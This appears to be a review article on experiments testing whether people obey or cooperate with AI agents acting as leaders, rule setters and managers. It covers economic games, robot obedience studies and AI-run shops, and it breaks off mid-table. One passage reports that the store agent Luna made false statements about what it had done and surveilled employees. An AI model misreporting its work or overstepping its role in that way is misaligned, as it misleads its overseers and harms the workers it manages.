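# AI agents as leaders: what experiments show about their influence on human behaviour

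## What does it mean for an AI agent to lead people, and how is it measured?

AI agents are AI systems that act over several steps rather than only answering a question. Some now do things that a person in charge would otherwise do, such as setting rules, giving instructions, making the first move in a group, proposing the method for a piece of expert work, or dividing money among people. Researchers have begun to test whether people follow these agents, using real participants and real payments. Most of the methods come from experimental economics, where researchers have spent more than two decades measuring how one person's visible choice changes the choices of others.

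### Agents, leaders and followers

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions on its own, with a language model determining which actions, in what order and how many. One example is a financial analyst agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an agent that plays ten rounds with a group can adjust in round five to what the group did in round four. Agency comes in degrees, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades systems by how independently they run, how much they can bring about, how complex their goals are and how wide a range of tasks they cover.

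A leader is a participant whose action, message, rule or proposal comes first or counts for more, and changes what others do. A follower decides after the leader or under its authority. An agent that has a leader's title but doesn't change what others do is not leading.

Leaders get their hold on followers in four different ways, and the experiments divide accordingly.

The most familiar form of leadership is authority, a position with power over the people below it. Becker, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research*, asked people to write a social media post and told them that "AI leader Charlie" would rate it. They earned between nothing and 50 cents, depending on the rating. The economist Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, would not have called this leadership, because he kept the word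 for cases where people follow voluntarily. The wider usage is convenient, since Charlie and an agent that merely moves first can both change behaviour, but Hermalin's distinction is still useful because someone who does as Charlie suggests may only be doing it for the money.

A leader without such power can still lead by example, moving first where others can see it, or by message, recommending what others should do. These two methods may not work equally well. In *Pre-election communication in public good games with endogenous leaders* (Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer, 2024), would-be leaders wrote statements before their group voted. Well-written statements won votes, but when followers later decided how much to contribute, they looked at what the leader had contributed and gave the statement little weight.

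Other leaders shape what a group agrees on, such as a wording, a convention or a verdict. They need no formal title, and the group may not notice them until someone asks. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), for example, participants rated how much AI had led their group's final description.

Finally, a leader can set the rules for who receives what and on which conditions. Bruttel and colleagues also gave their human leaders this power, letting them take any share of the group's joint proceeds before the followers split the rest equally. Because one participant can lead in two ways at once, an experimenter has to vary them separately to learn which one influenced the followers.

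An earlier paper, *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), sorts machines' influence on ethical behaviour by four social roles: role model, advisor, partner and delegate. A role model leads by example, and an advisor leads through its messages. A delegate acts on a person's behalf, so it is closer to a follower than a leader.

### The public goods game

Economists study leading by example mostly with the public goods game, in which contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. In the version that Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, used, four players receive 20 tokens each. Each player decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. If g is what a player contributes, then

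payoff of player i = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the others do, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. The same conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever each player's return per token is between 1/N and 1, where N is the size of the group. Below 1/N, contributing makes the group worse off too, and above 1 even a selfish player would contribute everything.

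| The four contributions | Total | A player who gave 20 ends with | Each other player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 32 | – |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | – | 20 |
| 20, 20, 20, 0 | 60 | 24 | 44 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 20, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Each player earns more if everyone contributes (32) than if nobody does (20). But a player who contributes nothing while the others contribute in full earns 44, and a player who is the only one to contribute earns 8.

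To add a leader, the experimenters let one player contribute first and show the amount to the other three, who then decide at the same time. The payoff formula stays the same. In the last row of the table, the leader gives all 20 tokens and the followers give 10 each. The four end with 110 tokens in total, instead of the 80 they would have had if nobody had given. The followers get the whole gain of 30, while the leader ends with 20, as she would have in a group of free riders. She breaks even when each follower gives half as much as she does, because each token she gives costs her 0.6 tokens, and the three followers together must give 1.5 tokens to make up for that loss.

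### What a human example does

Human followers usually give more than half of what their leader gives. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, pooled the raw data of 14 experiments with randomly chosen leaders. On average, players contributed 37.9% of their endowment in groups without a leader and 50.7% in groups with one, where leaders gave 59.6% and followers 47.8%. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, found in a meta-analysis that followers give about 79% of what the leader gives.

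With Eisenkopf and Kölpin's averages, a follower in the four-player game would earn about 26.7 tokens, a leader 24.3 and a player in a leaderless group 24.5. These figures are rough because the 14 experiments differed in group size and returns. They agree with Eichenseer's finding that leaders gain less than followers but are usually no worse off than they would have been in a leaderless group. Economists call the gap between leader and followers the leader's curse.

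Results vary a good deal around the average. Gächter and Renner found no gain from having a leader. Their groups with a leader contributed 9.64 tokens per player and their groups without one 10.24, a difference well within chance. Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leader on average, and the leaders gave less as the rounds went by. With only 12 groups of each kind, the comparison could easily have missed an effect of two or three tokens. *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* (Yu and Kocher, 2020) lists five studies that found higher contributions with a leader and six that found a weak effect or none. In the paper's own experiment, two members of each group earned twice as much from the project as the other two. A randomly chosen leader raised contributions only slightly, perhaps because members with unequal returns disagreed about what a fair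 contribution was.

Signalling could explain why people follow a leader's example even though they would earn more by keeping their tokens. If the leader knows something about the project's value that the followers don't, her contribution is evidence that the project is worth it. Another possible explanation is reciprocity, where followers repay a generous first move or are willing to give as long as others do.

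*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) reports an experiment that tested whether followers respond to a leader's example itself or to the information it signals. The 192 students played in pairs. Each could keep 40 pence or make a contribution that paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal odds. In sessions where only the leader knew the return, letting the follower see the leader's choice raised total contributions by about half, and followers copied a contribution 80.6% of the time. In sessions where both players knew the return, the leader had nothing to signal, and letting the follower see the leader's choice did not raise total contributions.

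Followers still reciprocated sometimes in those sessions. When the return was 30 pence, they contributed a third of the time if the leader had, and never if the leader had not. At that return, contributing costs the leader 10 pence and gains her 30 if the follower also contributes. She therefore breaks even if followers reciprocate a third of the time, so a leader who cared only about money had no reason to contribute.

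Potters and colleagues concluded that leaders influence followers mostly by signalling what they know about the return. That seems right for their game, but signalling can't explain all of a leader's influence, because contributions also rose in the experiments that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled, where the leader had no private information about the return. Gächter and Renner's data suggest that a leader's example also works partly by changing what followers expect of one another. They paid followers to guess how much the other followers would give. An extra token from the leader raised that guess by 0.37 tokens, and an extra token in what the others had given the round before raised it by 0.52. Followers then contributed close to what they expected from the rest. The leader's example works best in the first round, when followers have no earlier contributions to judge by, and a leader who starts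 low has trouble making up for it later.

With an AI agent, one of the two explanations may hold without the other. A person could trust an agent's information about what a project is worth and still feel no debt to it, because it gave up nothing of its own.

### How to isolate the leader's effect

Agent-led influence is a change in human decisions that an agent causes, measured against what people do without the agent or with a different one. Comparing agent-led groups with leaderless ones tests whether leadership has any effect, while comparing them with human-led groups tests whether the agent does as well as a person. Comparing groups whose agents behave differently tests which parts of that behaviour matter. Becker and colleagues made this last kind of comparison. All their participants had an AI leader, charismatic for some and matter-of-fact for others, so the study can measure the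 effect of the leader's style but not whether a human leader would have done better.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable. If leaders volunteer, the experimenter can't separate the effect of what they did from the effect of their character. In Yu and Kocher's data, groups led by a low-earning volunteer contributed 11.18 tokens per player, compared with 8.21 for groups led by a randomly chosen low earner. In rounds when nobody volunteered, groups contributed only 4.61, well below the 7.20 in groups that never had a leader. Looking only at groups with volunteer leaders would therefore overstate the benefit of leadership.

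Researchers also have to assign whole groups at random, because the members of a group influence each other. The 96 students in Gächter and Renner's experiment therefore count as only 24 independent observations.

Leaders react to their followers, even when they are picked by lot. Gächter and Renner's leaders reduced their contributions when the others fell short, so when leader and followers move together over ten rounds, part of the reason is that the followers influence the leader. Experimenters can remove that influence by using a scripted bot, a program that plays a fixed strategy, as the leader, but this makes the experiment less realistic. With a bot that always gives 20 tokens, they can measure how people respond to a steady example, but not whether a language model in the same position would set one.

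To test whether it matters that the leader is a machine, experimenters use another manipulation, the AI label. They tell some participants that their leader is an AI and others that it is a person, while keeping the leader's behaviour the same. Any difference in how participants respond then comes from what they believe about the leader. Experimenters have to assign this belief because, if participants guess, a clumsy message may make them both suspect an AI and reject the advice. The experimenters could then mistake the effect of the clumsy message for an effect of believing that the leader is an AI.

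To tell how much of a group's result is due to the leader and how much to the followers she happened to get, researchers have to observe the same leader with many groups. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) randomly assigned each of 249 human leaders to six groups of three human followers, and also had each of them lead six groups of three AI followers. The groups solved puzzles, such as finding the fault in a machine, in which each member had some clues that nobody else had. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to draw out their clues and give the final answer.

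To estimate a leader's effect, the researchers adjusted each group's score for the leader's own skills, such as fluid intelligence, typing speed and success at solving similar puzzles alone, and then examined what remained. Some of the remainder comes from the leader and some from the particular group, but only the leader's part recurs from group to group. Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised the group's score by about 0.55 standard deviations, or 0.65 without the adjustment for skills. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for leaders one standard deviation below average.

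People who led humans well also tended to lead AI agents well. Their scores with the two kinds of follower correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion got clearly better results with human groups, but this link was weak with AI followers.

In this experiment humans led agents, so the high correlation is no evidence that people would follow an agent. The same method can be used to study agents as leaders, and it should be easier to carry out, since a program can lead a hundred groups without getting tired or learning from earlier ones. But Weidmann and colleagues had 249 leaders, so they could estimate how much leaders vary. An experiment that runs one model with one set of instructions has only one leader, however many people follow it, and can't estimate that variation.

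## Do people obey an AI agent that is put in authority?

Americans in an online experiment obeyed a rule from ChatGPT about as often as they obeyed the same rule from another person. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports the experiment, which had 977 paid participants from Prolific, a research platform. Following the rule cost money and benefited nobody. Even so, 64.3% of participants complied when they read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 63.9% when they read that a person had.

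### The coins task

Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth $0.10 each, and one coin disappeared every second. Pressing a "Stop" button at any time saved the coins that were left. The one rule in the instructions was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus before pressing. This happened after 12 seconds, when 12 coins had gone, so a participant who followed the rule could earn at most 80 cents, while one who ignored it could press at once and take $2.

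Participants knew that the sign would change but not when, so they couldn't work out beforehand what waiting would cost. Ignoring the rule carried no penalty, but it didn't save time either, because those who stopped early had to sit through the remaining seconds. Before starting, participants had to correctly answer two questions about what they would earn by pressing at different moments.

The instructions for the two groups differed only in whether ChatGPT or "a US Prolific user" had chosen the rule. Both statements had some basis: the researchers had described the task to a ChatGPT model in 100 separate chats, and in 45 of them it chose to implement the rule. In an earlier pilot, 28.2% of 291 Prolific users had made the same choice. But the researchers had written the rule, and ChatGPT took no part in the task. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an AI label on a written rule.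 An agent that watches people, answers their objections or reacts when they disobey might get more obedience, or less.

Before collecting data, Suri and colleagues predicted that people would obey the human more than the AI. They found no significant difference, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 6.7 percentage points, the upper estimate from their earlier work of how much wanting to please the experimenter affects compliance. The likely range of the true difference fell within that limit, but with fewer than 500 people in each group, the data can't exclude a gap of about five points in either direction. People in some group games also behave the same under AI and human labels.

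### Why people follow a pointless rule

The compliance rate was nothing unusual. In an older task, participants steered a figure past traffic lights and earned more the faster they arrived, yet 62.5% obeyed a rule to wait for green that nobody enforced. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, found 65% in a simpler version of that task. To explain such results they proposed a framework called CRISP, which treats compliance (C) as a function of four things:

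C = f(R, I, S, P)

R stands for respect for rules regardless of the consequences, I for incentives such as fines and rewards, S for social expectations, and P for social preferences, meaning concern for the people a violation would affect. Compliance rises when breaking a rule hurts somebody else, or when the punishment is severe enough to leave people better off obeying.

In the coins task, the incentives all favour breaking the rule and a violation affects nobody else, so only R and S can explain why anyone waits. Social expectations are either descriptive beliefs about what other people do or normative beliefs about what people think one ought to do.

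Suri and colleagues paid participants for accurately guessing what share of the others had followed the rule. The average guess was 68.3% for ChatGPT's rule and 66.8% for the human's, both slightly too high. They also asked participants how socially appropriate it was to break the rule, first in their own opinion and then in the opinion of other Prolific users. None of the answers differed significantly between the two rule setters.

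To test whether expectations affected their behaviour, participants were also asked what they would do at each of five levels of disapproval, from a group in which hardly anyone minded a violation to one in which nearly everyone did. These choices could determine their bonus. With ChatGPT as the rule setter, 35% would obey and 18% would disobey whatever the others thought, while 36% would obey once enough people disapproved of disobedience. With a human rule setter, the shares were 37%, 15% and 39%.

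Average compliance with ChatGPT's rule rose from 44% at the lowest level of disapproval to 74% at the highest, and compliance with the human's rule rose from 44% to 80%. A second set of questions, about how many others complied, showed a similar but flatter pattern. Compliance with the human's rule was slightly higher at every level in both sets of questions. No single gap was statistically significant, but the direction matched the researchers' prediction.

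Roughly a third of participants obeyed simply because it was a rule, and another third went by what other people thought. Neither reason has much to do with who made the rule, which may be why the label made so little difference. The second reason also suggests that far fewer people could obey an agent's rule once they learn that nobody minds a violation.

### Felt closeness to the rule setter

Participants felt closer to Prolific users than to ChatGPT as rule setters. To show how close they felt, they slid together two circles, one representing themselves and the other the rule setter, until the overlap matched the relationship. On a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 11, Prolific users scored 5.7 on average and ChatGPT 3.9.

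Closeness to the rule setter didn't clearly predict who waited for the signal in the coins task. Under ChatGPT's rule, 66.8% of the half who felt closer to ChatGPT complied, compared with 61.7% of the more distant half, a gap that could easily be chance. Closeness did predict people's answers about whether they would follow the rule at different levels of disapproval. In those answers, each extra point of closeness went with about two percentage points more compliance, whether the rule setter was ChatGPT or a person. When hardly anyone disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 51% of the closer half said they would follow it, compared with 37% of the more distant half.

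This may explain the human's small lead in those answers. ChatGPT scored about 1.75 points lower on closeness than the human rule setter. Each point of closeness went with two percentage points of compliance, which predicts a gap of 3.5 percentage points. The actual gap was about three, and it vanished when Suri and colleagues added closeness to their statistical model. The arithmetic is suggestive at best, because the original gap was within the margin of error.

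The experiment also can't show that closeness causes obedience. Participants rated their closeness after making their decisions, so obeying ChatGPT may have made some of them feel closer to it. Agreeable people may also be more likely both to obey and to report feeling close to anyone. To test whether familiarity increases obedience, researchers would have to vary the familiarity themselves, for instance by having only some participants work with the agent first.

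Trust and general opinions about AI were less informative. Participants trusted ChatGPT and their fellow Prolific users almost equally, at 2.87 and 2.83 on a five-point scale, and those who liked AI were no more likely to follow its rule.

### Whom were participants obeying?

Participants may have been obeying the researchers rather than the AI agent, since the researchers had invited them, were paying them and had written the sentence "There is a rule for this." In earlier work with the same task, members of the team attributed the rule to the experimenter, to a supporter of the participant's own political party, to a political opponent or to an anonymous stranger, and compliance hardly changed. Suri and colleagues conclude that in abstract tasks like this one, people follow rules regardless of who sets them. The results would fit equally well if people follow a study's instructions and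 don't care whose name is on them.

Participants noticed who had set their rule, since they had to identify the rule setter correctly before continuing. Those given the human's rule also agreed more that it felt as if it came from a real person (3.43 on a five-point scale, against 2.45 for ChatGPT's rule). But people can notice who set a rule without letting it affect whether they obey. In a better test, the researchers would tell participants to stop whenever they like and an agent would tell them to wait.

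The stakes were also low. A random draw decided which of four parts of the study would count towards the bonus, so if each part was equally likely to be drawn, the expected cost of obeying was about 30 cents rather than $1.20. And the rule harmed nobody. Someone who waits 12 seconds under a rule supposedly set by ChatGPT might still refuse to deny a colleague a bonus on its orders, since she would then have to consider who is responsible for the result. Suri and colleagues suggest testing rules with moral consequences, rules that benefit the rule setter, and groups that can vote on whether to have an AI rule setter at all.

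### Robots that gave orders

Researchers had run harsher tests years earlier, with robots that told people to continue after they had asked to stop. They modelled these tests on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The man was an actor, and many participants kept giving shocks despite their own distress.

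Researchers at the University of Manitoba replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants renamed image files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000. The experimenter was either a person in a lab coat or Nao, a small, childlike humanoid robot that sat on the desk. Whenever participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on, and the session ended after 80 minutes or a fifth objection. Although the researchers had told everyone twice that they could quit at any time, 86% obeyed the person to the end and 46% obeyed the robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

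An operator in the next room controlled Nao's speech and gestures, while participants believed they were helping to test an advanced artificial intelligence. Nao's answers were also less varied than the human experimenter's, so part of the 40-point gap may be because Nao was less persuasive.

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, removed that difference by giving the human and the robots the same fixed lines. Participants searched blurry radar images for military vehicles and got ambiguous feedback on their performance. When they asked to stop, a coach told them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner), either in the room or on a live video link. The first study had 60 civilians, only ten for each combination of coach and location. Participants in the second were used to a strict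 military chain of command. Robot coaches kept participants going for up to 11 minutes, while human coaches kept the civilians going for about 21 minutes and the military group for nearly 28.

Three psychologists at SWPS University in Poland then returned to Milgram's procedure, with a robot giving the orders in one group and a professor in the other. For ethical reasons, they used only the first ten buttons of the shock generator, up to a supposed 150 volts. In each group, 18 of the 20 participants (90%) pressed all ten, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

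The Polish result is weak evidence that people obey a machine as readily as a human. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of nearly 20 points. It also left little room for a difference to appear, because almost everyone obeys that far whoever gives the orders. By contrast, renaming files for 80 minutes is a long enough ordeal for a more persuasive authority to get more obedience.

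The tasks also differ in how people refuse, which probably matters. In the coins task, people decided once, alone, and nobody heard them refuse. In the Manitoba and radar experiments, they had to say no several times to an authority that kept insisting. Most people find that more awkward with a person than with a machine, so a human authority has an advantage that it lacks when the rule is only a line of text.

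The robot's body seems to affect obedience less. Haring and colleagues found that a robot's human likeness and physical presence had only weak effects. When the Manitoba laboratory repeated its task with a disc-shaped robot and with a computer server, 38% of participants obeyed the robot and 50% obeyed the server, close to the 46% who obeyed Nao.

People had also put all of these robots in charge. The Manitoba researchers noted that participants may shift the authority from the robot to a person, or decide that a robot with a strange request must be malfunctioning. At SWPS, psychologists wrote the robot's script and a university organised the study, so a participant who pressed the tenth button may have trusted the university not to let anyone come to harm. The robot experiments may therefore have measured how well a machine passes on the authority of the institution that put it there.

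### AI managers

An AI manager's authority plainly comes from the employer, who controls people's pay. Evidence on whether staff obey such managers is limited. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes a pilot at Student Marketing Agency, a Canadian company whose employees work flexible hours from home. Inspira, which sells the AI manager, ran the pilot with academics from three American universities. The AI manager helped employees plan their days, reminded them of deadlines and checked their timekeeping. The 27 people in the pilot had a human manager, the AI manager or both.

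| Manager | Planned the workday in advance | Logged in on time |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45% | 44% |
| AI | 44% | 42% |
| Both | 72% | 46% |

With about nine people in each group, one or two conscientious employees could produce a difference of this size. People with both managers may also have planned more because two managers were reminding them. Nobody worked without a manager, so the pilot can't show that the AI manager had any effect. The basic figures are also in doubt. Grensing-Pophal's *Is There Management Potential for AI?*, which appears to describe the same pilot, puts the success rate for planning at 74.32% with the AI manager and 60.41% with the human one. This study is too weak to support the claim that an AI manager does about as well as a human one.

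*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better experiment on what happens when an AI manager decides people's pay. The researchers built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 players as workers. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, which takes a series of steps that players can approach in different ways. After every round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents and 50 cents respectively.

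The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a fellow participant who had done very well in training. The second was a human who saw an AI system's recommendation first. The third was that AI system alone, which followed rules about how quickly a worker should get through the steps. The fourth was a different AI system, which the researchers had trained on other people's ratings of recorded games.

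| Manager | Average wage per round | Felt fairness | Reported motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29¢ | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Human with AI recommendation | 26¢ | no clear change | no clear change |
| Rule-based AI | 18¢ | no clear change | no clear change |
| AI trained on ratings | 11¢ | lower | lower |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than human managers, but they felt no less fairly treated and no less motivated. Dong and colleagues think a poor rating hurts less when it comes from a machine, because people don't take it as a sign of disrespect. One of their results supports this. Workers with a human manager found a rating much fairer when it matched or exceeded their opinion of themselves than when it fell short. With the rule-based AI, this gap in perceived fairness was less than half as large. When a human delivered ratings that the AI had influenced, workers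 reacted much as they did to other human managers.

But the workers may also have had little to complain about. Before the first round, 61% of them had described themselves as intermediate, and the rule-based AI gave that rating 88% of the time. There was no clear evidence that it rated workers below their own estimate more often than human managers did. It rarely rated them above their estimate, whereas the human managers were generous. The workers under the AI never found out about this generosity because they couldn't see what anyone else earned or talk to one another. In an ordinary company, they probably would find out.

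The second AI system shows that workers' tolerance has a limit. It rated 47% of performances as beginner level, which paid nothing, and its workers found it less fair and lost motivation. The experiment can't separate whether this was due to the size of the pay cut or the way the system judged them. Workers also reported their own motivation before each round, and they played Minecraft for only 40 minutes, which is a short time to work under a manager that pays little.

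Researchers have tested agents in hiring on a far larger scale. Bloomberg Tax's *Study Adds Nuance to AI Investment Debate* (2025) reports that a team from the University of Chicago and Erasmus University Rotterdam randomly assigned 67,000 job seekers to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. The results on how well the interviews brought out strong candidates were unfavourable to human recruiters. The experiment is weaker evidence about obedience, since an applicant who wants the job has to answer any interviewer's questions.

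### Agents that hire and fire

A few agents have already managed real staff. The best-documented examples come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts agents in charge of small businesses. These are cases rather than experiments, because nobody ran the same shop under a human manager for comparison. The company also benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for its San Francisco store beyond marketing.

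That store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists problems from Luna's first weeks: false statements about what it had done, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

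In August 2026 Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the store's attendance policy, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the policy and needed a reminder before it acted. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna had warned the worker repeatedly, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna could therefore recommend a dismissal, but people made the final decision, which also matters for the legal limits on automated management.

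The worker arrived late seventeen times despite repeated warnings, which is little sign of feeling bound to obey. But a manager that loses track of its own policy is easy to ignore, and the worker might have treated a lax human manager the same way. Andon Labs said that a human would probably have reached the same decision sooner, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Other workers at the store described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", but they still worked for one.

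PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and gave another agent, Mona, a budget and full authority to run it. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all without human help.

The staff of a Stockholm café didn't simply obey Mona, the AI agent that managed it. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see its strangest purchases.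 They knew more about running a café than Mona did and could tell at once when an order made no sense.

Correcting an AI manager is harder when the worker can't see how it reached a decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) collects workers' accounts of AI systems that assign tasks or recommend a course of action. It reports that workers had to justify departing from the system but needed little explanation for following it. One worker said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Workers in this position may comply to avoid an argument, without accepting the system's authority.

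That would help explain why people's stated views differ so much from what they do. ASIS International's *You’re Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* reports a survey of 3,000 business leaders by Workday, which sells personnel software. Three quarters said they would be comfortable working alongside AI agents, but only 30% would be comfortable taking orders from one. In the coins task, more than twice that share followed ChatGPT's rule, although the people and the situations were different. Someone who dislikes taking orders from an agent may still follow them when refusing takes more effort than it seems worth. The accounts in *From Tool to Agent* also suggest a drawback that compliance rates don't measure. Workers had fewer chances to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn under the AI systems than under their human managers.

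## Does an agent's example or message make people cooperate?

In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), people contributed about the same amount whether the scripted bot in their group gave everything it had in every round or gave nothing. Whether they believed the bot was a person or an AI also made no clear difference. A leader without power over others can influence them only through its example and its words. This experiment is weak evidence against the influence of example, because participants could hardly see what the bot gave. Agents that talk to people have had larger effects, both good and bad.

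### One bot among three people

The 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Every player received 100 tokens per round. The researchers multiplied the group's contributions by 1.5 and split the result equally among the four players, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it.

Some groups read that the fourth player was a human, and others read that it was an AI. In both cases, the player was a bot that either gave all 100 tokens every round, matched the average contribution from the previous round, or gave nothing. Mutzner and colleagues predicted that the AI label would lower contributions, the generous bot would raise them, and the free-riding bot would erode them.

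In all six combinations of label and strategy, people gave roughly 40 to 50 tokens at first and gradually decreased to between 30 and 40, a typical decline for this game. The estimated differences were small, and every interval includes zero.

| Comparison | Difference in tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human label instead of AI label | +1.09 | −5.31 to 7.49 |
| Matching bot instead of always-giving bot | −2.82 | −8.24 to 2.59 |
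| Free-riding bot instead of always-giving bot | +1.10 | −4.54 to 6.73 |

Earlier contributions were a better predictor of what people gave. A participant gave 0.28 tokens more for each extra token she had given in the previous round, and 0.14 more for each extra token from the others. She responded to the others in the same way under both labels. Mutzner and colleagues call this "normative equivalence", meaning that the same reciprocity sustains cooperation in mixed groups as in human ones, not that people see the AI as an equal.

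After the ten rounds, each participant made one choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a member of the same group, to test whether cooperative habits from the group would carry over. In this two-player game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Around half of the participants cooperated in most conditions. About two thirds did after playing with a matching bot labelled as AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants who had contributed more to the group were more likely to cooperate, and the label didn't change that.

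### What the null result can rule out

The experiment is fairly good evidence that the AI label does not have a large effect. People in groups with the label gave an average of half a token less over the game, and Mutzner and colleagues calculate that the true gap is unlikely to exceed about 4 tokens. Disbelief does not explain the result, which held when they excluded the 44 participants who had doubted what they read about their group.

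But their margin is probably too narrow. The statistical model allows for differences between individuals but not between groups, even though members of a group react to one another. With only about 80 groups, or about 13 for each combination of label and strategy, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several tokens between two strategies.

The findings on strategy are weak evidence about leading by example, because the bot contributed at the same time as everyone else, and participants then saw only the group's total and their own payoff. If the other three had given 100 tokens between them, a participant couldn't tell whether one of them had given all 100 or each had given a third.

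Even if a bot had influenced people in the usual way, the effect would have been hard to detect. If the figure of 0.14 refers to the average of the other three members, a bot that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises that average by 33 and a participant's next contribution by less than 5. The model also controls for the others' previous contributions. If these include the bot's, the model removes the main way a generous bot could have influenced anyone. The raw averages don't have this problem, but they largely overlapped too. To test an agent's example properly, researchers would have to let the agent contribute first and show the group how much it gave.

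### The machine penalty

Many earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap called the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, give the example of human drivers, who are more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to another driver. Sometimes people cooperate less simply because they know their partner is a machine. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots drew more cooperation than people did in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The bots lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with bots.

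The penalty may have been absent from Mutzner and colleagues' game because people were in the majority, so a participant who held back tokens from the AI also held them back from two other people. Mutzner and colleagues point to an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which participants believed all their partners were machines. The penalty did appear in that experiment, and it took both rewards and punishments from other players to eliminate it.

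A human majority can't be the whole explanation, though. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) reports a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which 402 participants had partners labelled as human or AI, with various genders. According to Mutzner and colleagues, cooperation didn't differ significantly between the two labels, even though each participant faced a single partner.

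### Why people cooperated with a fair agent

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent that could talk would overcome the penalty, and they found that it depended on the agent's character. Their 1,152 participants were students at five Chinese universities. Each played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every time, for these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
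|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 70 each | You 10, partner 80 |
| **You defect** | You 80, partner 10 | 40 each |

Before choosing, each partner sent the other two messages. Some participants played with other students and some with agents running on GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Cooperative agents were told to care about their partner's points as well as their own, and selfish agents to care only about their own. Fair agents were told to value fairness and both players' points, but to put themselves somewhat first. None of the instructions told an agent which option to choose or whether to keep its promises.

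Only the fair agents got about as much cooperation as human partners did. The table gives each gap in standard deviations, first for participants who knew their partner was an "intelligent machine" and then for those who knew only that it might be one.

| Persona | How the agent played | Gap to human partners, participants informed | Gap, participants not informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Nearly always cooperated, kept its promises | −0.52 | −0.19 |
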